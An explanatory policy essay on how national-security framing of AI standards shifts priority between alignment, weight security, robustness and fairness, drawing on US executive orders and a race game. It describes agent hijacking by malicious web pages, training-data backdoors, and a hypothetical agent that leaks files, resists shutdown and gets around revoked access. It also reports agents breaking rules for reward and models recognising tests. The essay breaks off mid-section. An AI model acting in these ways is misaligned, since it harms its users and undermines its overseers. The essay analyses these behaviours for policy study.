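# How national-security framing of AI standards changes which safety properties get priority

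## What are the safety properties, and what is a national-security framing?

Governments give different reasons for regulating, testing and setting standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A *national-security framing* justifies a measure by defence, foreign adversaries or national advantage. A *public-safety framing* justifies it by the need to protect people from harm, whoever or whatever causes it. A *safety property* is any feature of an AI system, or of the way people handle it, that a rule can require or a test can measure. Documents with either framing can call for many such properties, from resistance to hackers to equal treatment of job applicants.

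The hypothesis is that a national-security framing shifts attention from alignment (roughly, whether a system pursues the goals it should) to protection against foreign adversaries. If so, documents justified by national security should require less on alignment, and more on theft, tampering and hostile use, than documents that treat comparable systems as a matter of public safety.

### The properties

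*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to an agreed vocabulary, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text. It defines *alignment* as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, which could be those of developers, users or whole societies. In practice, the term also implies that a system should keep to its goals and limits even when nobody is attacking it or checking on it.

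*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it. This can happen without misalignment, though writers often conflate the two. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists misalignment as one of several possible sources of lost control, alongside self-replication and deception. The previous edition of the Bengio report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), distinguishes systems that actively undermine human control from a "passive" loss, and considers whether anyone designed or instructed the active systems to undermine it. A saboteur could therefore cause a loss of control with a system that follows instructions perfectly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues further that AI can disrupt human affairs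 enough for people to lose control even if no AI gains it.

*Robustness* means that a system keeps performing as required under unusual conditions, such as when a camera is in fog or a question is in dialect. *Adversarial robustness* is robustness to deliberate attacks. *Misuse safeguards* stop a user from getting harmful help, for example with a weapon or a hack.

*Weight security* protects a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, from theft or tampering. Someone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) describe a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, that defines each security level by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand. They estimate that an AI company could reach level 3, which protects against moderately sophisticated attackers, in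 about a year, but that level 5, which protects against states with billion-dollar budgets, would take at least five years and need the government's help.

*Fairness* means that a system does not treat people worse because of traits such as sex or race. *Transparency* means both how much people can know about what shaped a system's output and how much its developer discloses. Bengio and colleagues define transparency but have no glossary entry for fairness. They narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped the previous edition's discussion of bias, so a document can drop a property without any appeal to national security.

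### One leak, four causes

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent, a language model with software that lets it open files, read web pages and send messages. The agent sends a folder of confidential contracts to a server outside the company. Which safety property failed depends on why the agent sent the folder, though the network log may look the same whatever the reason.

| Why the agent sent the files | Property the case tests | Adversary |
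|---|---|---|
| Someone tampered with its training | Weight security | Whoever tampered |
| A web page told it to | Adversarial robustness | The author of the page |
| Its user asked it to | Misuse safeguards | The user, if the user means harm |
| It pursued a goal of its own | Alignment, and control if nobody can stop it | None |

Tampering can happen months before the leak. An attacker can plant a backdoor by slipping doctored examples into the training data or editing the weights directly. The model then behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears in its input. Including doctored data under weight security stretches the term a little, since the attacker changes the weights only indirectly, through training.

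The web page is a case of *agent hijacking*. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical note from CAISI, the US government's AI testing and standards centre, attributes the weakness to design. An agent generally receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as a single input, without a clear separation between them. CAISI's staff tested an attack very close to the example by adding it to AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. The attack makes the agent send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient. In a related exercise on a model from October 2024, the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, while attacks that testers wrote for that model worked 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the gap still shows why a robustness score means little without a *threat model*, a statement of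 who or what might cause harm and by what means.

When the user asks for the transfer, nothing has malfunctioned. The same request could come from a lawyer authorized to send the contracts or from an employee about to join a competitor, so safeguards depend on permissions and on knowing who the user is, as well as on the model.

An agent's own goal can be as ordinary as meeting a deadline. An agent told to finish an analysis by Friday might move the files to a faster machine elsewhere because nobody told it that confidentiality mattered more. In a worse case, it might copy the files out so that it can keep working after a shutdown. If administrators revoke its access and it finds a way around that, this is a loss of control.

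Transparency matters here because investigators could not tell the four causes apart without records of the agent's training and of what it read. Fairness is not relevant, since an agent can treat everyone equally and still leak their contracts.

The intuition behind the hypothesis is that an analyst who begins by asking who would attack a system will find the tamperer, the malicious web page and the dishonest user, but may never consider an agent with its own goal. A crude version of the hypothesis fails for the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued by CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The notice is about security, yet it lists uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives alongside hijacking, poisoned data and backdoors. A NIST summary more plainly describes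 models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". The notice mostly omits the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, even though that danger involves an adversary.

The notice covers misaligned behaviour where it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems, so an agent that left every file in place but gave its user slanted advice would probably fall outside it. Still, a requirement can guard against misalignment without mentioning it, because some measures work regardless of cause. NIST asked about human approval for consequential actions, and such a rule could stop all four leaks, provided the approver is somebody other than the user.

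### What a standard is and how it comes to bind

A technical standard is a written specification that many parties agree to follow. It can set requirements, describe a test method, or sometimes just define a common vocabulary. Committees write most standards. Companies, universities and government agencies send experts to national standards bodies, which send delegates to international ones such as the International Organization for Standardization. In the United States, NIST takes part in that work and publishes its own guidance. The armed forces also write standards for their equipment.

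Most standards are voluntary at first and gain force when a customer's contract or a law refers to them. The US military writes NIST's requirements for protecting sensitive information into its contracts, so a supplier that ignores them risks losing the business. Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Aviation is stricter, because a regulator must approve each aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) contrasts this approach with the general-purpose tests that AI companies favour. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

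A standard also needs something to measure. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that sell AI security services, want rules on weights to specify encryption, access controls and network separation, each with measurable properties, because an instruction to protect the weights "adequately" is too vague. Alignment is much harder to specify this way than weight security, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A committee might therefore leave alignment out of a standard because it has no good test for it, and from the outside this would look the same as leaving it out because of a national-security framing.

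### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the classic account of how issues become security issues in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argued that no issue is inherently a security issue. In the process they called *securitization*, a speaker presents something valued as facing a threat to its survival. If an audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. Speaking is part of the act of securitizing, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later formulation by Buzan and Wæver, in which a community comes "to treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object", where the referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger.

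In an AI case, the speaker might be a president who tells Congress and the public that a rival's lead in AI endangers the nation, and who restricts the sale of advanced chips for that reason. The exceptional measure can also be removing a rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they turn choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of survival, which creates a nearly irresistible case against regulation.

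Securitization can also present humanity, rather than a nation, as the thing under threat. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the US, the EU and China, counts warnings of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves. A researcher who warns that misaligned AI could end humanity makes the same kind of argument as a minister who warns that a rival state could win the AI race. Securitization is therefore broader than national-security framing, and some of it pushes towards prioritizing alignment.

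The main criticism of the theory concerns the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, finds that the original account made securitization depend on the audience's acceptance but barely explained what acceptance is. Wæver has conceded that the term needs a better definition. There may also be several audiences with different powers. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, Tony Blair lacked the moral support of the British public but obtained Parliament's formal agreement. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that securitization has succeeded. According to the survey, this is a poor measure because policies change by degrees.

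For a study of AI policy, that remedy has a worse flaw: it is circular. If a policy change proves that securitization took place, securitization cannot also explain the change. A study can avoid this by judging a document's framing only from its stated reasons and its priorities only from its requirements.

### Three justifications in one document

A document's reasons can be hard to identify because it may offer several. Defence concerns hostile states and armed force. Economic competitiveness concerns markets, adoption and a country's position against its rivals, and it starts to become a security framing when the argument turns to national advantage. Public safety concerns harm to people from any source. The background section of NIST's January notice first raises competitiveness, saying that insecure agents may slow adoption and so hurt the US economy. The next sentence raises public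 safety, saying that security flaws may one day contribute to catastrophic harm through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Companies also combine reasons. In a 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Amazon argued that open markets serve both the country's economic and national-security interests.

Any of the three can justify the same requirement. A government might order a developer to guard its weights to keep them from a foreign intelligence service, to protect a domestic industry's investment, or to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists. The engineers would do similar work in each case but plan for different attackers, and on RAND's scale that can mean five years of work instead of one.

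*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) handles the mixture by scoring policy documents on each attribute separately. Its national-security score gives weight to export controls, cyber defence and coordination among security agencies. Its "safety and security" score covers testing, incident reporting, human oversight and outside audits. This seems better than sorting documents into two categories, since one document can score highly on both attributes, although the scores will partly overlap because both include cybersecurity.

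### What "AI security" means

The phrase "AI security" is also ambiguous. Gekker and colleagues point out that it may refer to protecting AI systems from attackers or to what advanced AI means for national security, including how to protect the nation from AI. Some speakers intend both meanings.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes distinguishing the two by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. In its example from computer networks, a sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the recipient can detect whether noise on the line has corrupted the text. A forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so preventing forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key. Under this distinction, the agent that obeys a malicious web page is a security failure, and the agent with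 its own goal is a safety failure.

Usage does not follow the scheme. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and reserve security for resistance to technical interference. NIST included misaligned objectives in a notice about security. Gekker and colleagues include the containment of potentially malicious AI agents in their working definition of AI security. Khlaaf and Myers West object altogether to how the AI field uses "safety". In the engineering of nuclear plants and weapons, the word means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and they think AI researchers have muddled it by mixing in alignment. US military policy uses another vocabulary, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When a government institute replaces "safety" with "security" in its name, readers can't tell from the new word alone whether its staff have stopped working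 on alignment.

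## How could a security framing change what a standard asks for?

Framing a standard around security could shift its requirements away from alignment in at least five ways. Authors may expect every danger to come from an adversary. Security agencies may take over the testing. Risks that testers can demonstrate today may take attention from other risks. Results may become secret. Fear of losing a race may reduce the effort that each side will spend on safety. Several of these could affect the same document, and some could reduce its alignment requirements even if nobody had mentioned security.

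### Dangers without an adversary

Security engineers usually start with an attacker, as RAND does in its scale for model weight security. A standard written this way would leave out an agent that leaks contracts to meet a deadline, because no attacker is involved. It can therefore omit misalignment even if nobody decided that misalignment was unimportant. It would also leave out a camera that fails in fog and a hiring tool that marks down women.

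Researchers can check for this mechanism by listing the hazards that a security-justified document requires somebody to test for and counting how many can arise without an attacker. NIST's January 2026 notice shows that such hazards can appear in a security document, but the notice only requests information and doesn't require anyone to test for them. The mechanism is probably real if misaligned objectives appear in background sections but not in the requirements, and it isn't real if security documents regularly require tests for them.

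### Who writes the test

Security agencies test for the dangers they know about. Staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's advice on building a bomb would work, and an intelligence agency knows how spies steal files. Neither has any special reason to know how a model comes to pursue the wrong goal. Some AI companies have asked for these agencies' involvement. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, quotes 2025 submissions to the US government in which Anthropic asked for federal capacity to assess powerful models quickly and OpenAI asked for classified intelligence about threats.

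Timing is the best test of whether testers' expertise shapes what gets tested. If it does, the content of the tests should change when the testers change, and renaming an institute while keeping the same staff should make little difference. An institute that hired intelligence officers and kept testing alignment as before would be evidence against this explanation.

### Loose terms and military safety practice

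Khlaaf and Myers West have nearly the opposite worry. They argue that the looser methods of AI developers are displacing defence's demanding tradition of safety engineering. That tradition starts from a numerical limit on risk. For nuclear power, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers also grade safeguards by how often they fail when needed, from less than 0.01% of the time at the strictest level to as much as 10% at the loosest. In CAISI's hijacking exercise, the best existing attack succeeded against the AI agent 11% of the time, so the agent would not meet even the loosest level.

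On this account, AI developers have kept established safety and security terms but changed their meanings. In engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind has instead written of a robustness target "based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West think this reverses the proper order, in which society sets the target and the safety case shows that the system meets it. In cybersecurity, *red-teaming* is a simulated attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, it usually means probing a model for harmful outputs and then patching its safeguards.

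An official who sees the familiar words may approve a system that would fail the older checks. The Pentagon created Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, then replaced it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Using commercial models also exposes the military to their supply chains, so someone who tampers with a public model or its training data may compromise a military system built on it. Rushing to adopt AI for security reasons can therefore weaken the properties that a security framing is supposed to favour.

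This evidence consists of definitions and examples, and it doesn't establish that a particular weapons programme accepted a worse system than it otherwise would have. It also gives little support to anyone who wants more alignment testing, because Khlaaf and Myers West regard alignment as a subjective measure that has no place in a safety assessment. If defence engineers who share their view wrote the standards, reliability would get more priority, but alignment might still get less.

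### Risks that testers can demonstrate

In an afternoon, a tester can show a minister a model breaking into a computer. It is much harder to show that a model would pursue the wrong goal if it detected no sign of being monitored, because many models can now recognise tests. Officials who fear a rival's next move may also want answers quickly, which favours risks that already have tests.

But public-safety regulators face the same difficulty, so the security framing is to blame only if alignment gets less priority in security documents than in public-safety documents about similar systems from the same period. The summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face provides a natural experiment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly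 break rules in pursuit of reward. A lack of such demonstrations was a large part of the problem if standards written since then set more requirements for agents' own conduct under both framings, but not if only the public-safety standards do.

### Secret results

Trade secrets already hide much of what AI companies know about their models. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that military classification also hides how the armed forces use those models. A standards committee cannot adopt a classified test method that its members are not allowed to read, and outside researchers cannot find mistakes in it.

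Governments have the most reason to hide results about weapons and hacking, and less reason to hide a finding that a model flatters its users. A secretive institute could therefore publish relatively more about alignment even while doing less work on it. If an institute instead keeps publishing detailed results on hacking but stops saying much about alignment, secrecy is a poor explanation for the change.

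### Fear of losing a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this fear as a simple game in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

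Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1 start with total safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. Both stop cutting when they reach 0.5, because going down to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.238, and going back up to 0.6 would lower it to 0.243. Each team's expected payoff is now half what it was at the start, and the chance of a disaster is 50%.

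If the enmity is halved, each team expects a payoff of 0.75 when both maintain total safety, because a rival's success is worth something too. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would lower its expected payoff to 0.738, so neither team cuts and there is no disaster.

The general rule comes from balancing the gain from a small cut against its cost. A cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for better-informed teams. With µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

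| What each team knows | Safety level | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | Leader's: Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger, and so does having information about where the teams stand, compared with having none. A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close cannot be careful without risking its lead. Secrecy between rivals can therefore reduce the danger in some cases, although the paper warns that it also gets in the way of trust.

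A security framing would affect this game mainly by raising the enmity, *e*. A politician who describes a rival's lead as a national catastrophe is arguing for a value near 1. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Taken literally, his claim makes a rival's success worse than a disaster. That would put *e* above 1, which the paper excludes.

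The result depends heavily on the score *c* − *s*, in which each unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. If an aligned model is also easier to deploy, some safety work doesn't slow a team down. The game also has only one prize and nobody to enforce an agreement. A regulator who made every team adopt total safety would leave each team's chance of winning unchanged and double its payoff in the first example. The model therefore supports binding standards among companies in one country, and the hard case is a rival whom no regulator can reach.

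The game also includes only one kind of safety, so on its own it predicts less precaution of every sort and no shift from alignment to weight security. Predicting a shift requires the added assumption that some precautions help a team win. Keeping a rival from stealing the model weights protects a lead, so a government in a race would keep funding that while cutting other precautions.

### "Win first, tidy up later"

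Abiri calls the political version of this logic the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove. The main evidence is what companies told the US government in March 2025, when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wrote that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on security grounds. Anthropic asked the government to find and remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every proposal, including a request to loosen copyright rules on training data.

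These letters show that companies found the security argument useful, but not that it changed anyone's mind. The presidential order behind the plan had already named "global AI dominance" as the goal, so companies that wanted a hearing had good reason to repeat it. Companies also requested government testing capacity in the same letters, so they used the language of rivalry to ask for some kinds of oversight as well as for less oversight.

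Abiri then argues that the sacrifice fails even as a security policy, because it works only if the resulting lead lasts, regulation causes serious delay, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment destroys.

The evidence is strongest on whether a lead lasts. The top US model's lead over its closest Chinese rival on one public ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at 2–3 months in 2026, down from 12–14 months. A short lead could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly, as many advocates of racing expect.

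The evidence on delay is mixed. US regulators now review new drugs in about 10 months, compared with about 27 before Congress reformed the process in 1992, so oversight need not be slow. But drug review is only loosely comparable to AI regulation, and one of the article's own examples suggests that oversight can be slow. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months while they assessed it. Abiri uses the case to show that China regulates AI too, but six months is longer than the gap the Asia Society reported.

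One argument is that deregulation makes a country less secure overall, exposing it to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to wider access to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. This is a national-security case for regulation, so a security framing need not lead to sacrificing regulation.

### Is the race real?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking as if there were one. Either the race or the talk could lead people to cut corners on safety and governance. AI Impacts, a research group, draws a related distinction between people who are racing and incentives that make racing the best selfish choice. Only the incentives could justify the risks racers impose on everyone else.

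Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made the stronger claim that the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", in a 2025 paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). On this view, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, is mostly between American companies, and some who promote the story stand to profit from it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) similarly traces talk of an AI cold war largely to securitization.

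The evidence on China is fairly good but limited. Its main national AI strategy is about spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, according to *Transformer*, and the government has not moved to gather computing power for a single large project. Rendall and colleagues also concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. These sources are not fully independent, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the *Transformer* article and Rendall and colleagues cite that work. Plans can also change before anyone outside Beijing notices.

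Defenders of racing can accept much of this. Xi Jinping has called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, themselves call rivalry inevitable for now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both linked a more democratic world to democracies winning the race. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes a common form of the argument, in which China would race whatever the United States did, so restraint would gain nothing.

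In the race game with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams both start at a safety level of 0.5. If one moves to total safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only 12.5% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%. Restraint by one side therefore looks unattractive. But if the rival is taking every precaution, a purely selfish team does best at a safety level of about 0.82, well above 0.5. So a government that wrongly believes its rival is reckless will take more risk than even its own interest requires, and the rival may then take more risk too.

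Events in September 2026 made it harder to treat talk of an AI race as merely a tool of the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump declined, citing China, and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). But in June he had signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*), so his government did not count every day of delay as a loss.

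### Predictions

Three of the mechanisms leave different marks on the requirements of a security-framed document:

| If this is at work | Alignment | Robustness without an attacker | Misuse safeguards | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors expect an adversary | Missing | Missing | Strong | Strong |
| Demonstrable risks come first | Weak until a good test exists | Present | Strong | Strong |
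| Fear of losing a race | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Alignment does badly in every row, so its absence alone is weak evidence about the cause. The middle columns are more useful for telling the causes apart. Engineers have long known how to test a camera in fog, so dropping the fog test while keeping the hacking test suggests that a document was written with an adversary in mind, rather than that fog performance was hard to measure. Misuse safeguards slow a release and annoy paying customers, so we would expect a government driven by the race to weaken them and one worried about terrorists and hackers to strengthen them.

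The other two mechanisms show up over time. If expertise matters, we should expect priorities to shift only after security agencies take over the testing. If secrecy matters, we should expect institutes to publish less about weapons and hacking in particular.

Similarly demanding alignment provisions in security and public-safety documents from the same period, about similar systems, would be strong evidence against the whole hypothesis. The dates have to match because the evidence of misalignment has grown so quickly. A public-safety law from late 2026 might demand more than a security order from 2023 because its drafters had more evidence.

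## Which safety properties do US presidential orders name?

A US president can direct federal agencies by executive order, and the defence and intelligence agencies in particular by national security memorandum. Neither can create new duties for a private company unless Congress has passed a law that allows it, so a president can name a safety property much more easily than make a company test for it. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both justified their AI policies partly by national security, but they named different properties and demanded very different things of developers.

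### A defence law and a long list of harms

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Its opening paragraph justifies the order by citing fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition alongside risks to national security. Its eight guiding principles include civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and support for workers. The principle on safety and security calls for tests to help ensure that AI systems "function as intended" and resist misuse and dangerous modification.

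Most of the order told agencies to write guidance. The compulsory provisions on testing relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act to make companies report on any potential *dual-use foundation model* that they were developing or meant to develop. Such a model has four features:

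- It has trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from the data without human labels.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
- It works across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

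The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

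Safeguards didn't exempt a model from the definition. CNAS (2023), a US defence think tank, explained the phrase about easy modification in an annotated copy of the order, noting that companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but others can often train the refusals away for a few hundred dollars.

The order came closest to alignment in its example about evading control, but that example concerns what a model can do, whereas alignment concerns what a model tends to do. A model that could deceive its overseers but never did would still meet the definition. The wording also doesn't specify who does the evading, so it might cover a model that helped its user disguise what another AI system was doing. Still, Paul Scharre of CNAS described all three examples as potential national security risks, so at least one defence analyst in 2023 already counted the loss of control over AI as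 a security problem.

Companies had to report their training plans and how they protected training against sophisticated threats. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on those tests, the results had to cover any testing on four topics: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Self-replication is a control problem that can occur without an attacker. But the interim rule covered only tests that companies had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested for self-replication had nothing to report about it.

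Until Commerce set other conditions, the duty to report applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also applied to data centres able to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Running at full capacity, such a data centre would reach the general threshold in about 12 days and the biological one in about 17 minutes. The lower biological threshold suggests that the drafters took biological weapons seriously.

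Fairness appears throughout the order's principles, and its definition of red-teaming covers discriminatory outputs and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The interim list of test results that companies had to hand over includes neither. A likely reason is that the order relied on a defence-production statute, under which a demand for data on bioweapons is easier to defend than a demand for data on biased hiring tools. A security framing can also narrow a standard in this way, because officials who care about many properties may be able to compel action only on those that fit the law they are using.

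### Autonomy in a security memorandum

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) gave national security a much larger role. It warns that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" and has a section on foreign spies. Its opening section also warns that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent", contrary to the hypothesis, which predicts that this kind of document would neglect dangers without an adversary.

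Section 3.3(c) made the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that later became CAISI, the main point of contact for AI companies. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release, covering risks relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", plus other risks as appropriate. Under the same paragraph, the tests shall also address, "as appropriate", risks to human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

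The paragraph doesn't define system autonomy, but a later one gives some idea of what Biden's staff meant. It directed the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, a deadline that fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office. The tests had to cover the models' capacity to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously and to automate the development of other dangerous models. As in Order 14110, both tests measure capability, so a model that scored zero on both could still pursue the wrong goal in its ordinary work.

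The memorandum assigned the classified tests to security agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Department of Energy was to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, and then evaluate a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. For chemical and biological threats, the memorandum first called for a plan for future classified tests. It also told defence, intelligence and civilian agencies to prioritise research on robustness, reliability and AI safety, which could include *interpretability* (working out what happens inside a model).

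The same president signed Order 14110 and NSM-25 within a year, so a change of party can't explain the differences between them. NSM-25, the more security-focused document, still includes control and makes autonomy an explicit subject for government testing, but it covers civil rights only with a weaker "as appropriate". The comparison is imperfect because the memorandum supplemented the order, which remained in force, so it didn't need to repeat everything in the order. Still, within this administration, the security framing reduced the priority of fairness more than that of control.

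### From repeal to the Action Plan

Trump rescinded Biden's Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance "America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, with the aim of undoing any that conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days. It requires only one property of AI systems, freedom from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". It doesn't mention alignment, control, robustness, misuse or the protection of weights.

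The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) includes some safety properties alongside the goal of dominance. One of its headings calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". The plan notes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. It recommends a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

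This is a military argument for work that alignment researchers also want. A commander can't rely on a weapon that behaves unpredictably, even if nobody has tampered with it. The plan funds research but sets no standard for a company to meet before releasing a model. Its robustness programme also names only adversarial robustness, although the plan separately calls for AI in safety-critical uses to detect "performance shifts", which can occur without an attack.

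The tests in the plan mostly concern adversaries. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was also to examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. For data centres that handle military and intelligence work, the plan recommends new technical standards and protection against attacks by the most capable states.

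The word "alignment" does appear in a testing task, but it refers to whether Chinese models show "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", which CAISI is to study. Fairness also takes a different form. Under the plan, the government should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and NIST should delete diversity, misinformation and climate change from its risk framework.

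In December 2025 Trump invoked foreign rivalry to oppose state AI laws. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) describes the country as in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argues that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It criticises a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination because the law may force models to produce false results. That objection is about accuracy and doesn't depend on foreign rivalry, but describing AI development as a race makes the law look dangerous as well as mistaken.

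### How Order 14409 works

The June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals almost entirely with hacking. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities, and it sets up a clearing house to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Section 3 covers the models themselves. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a process with these steps:

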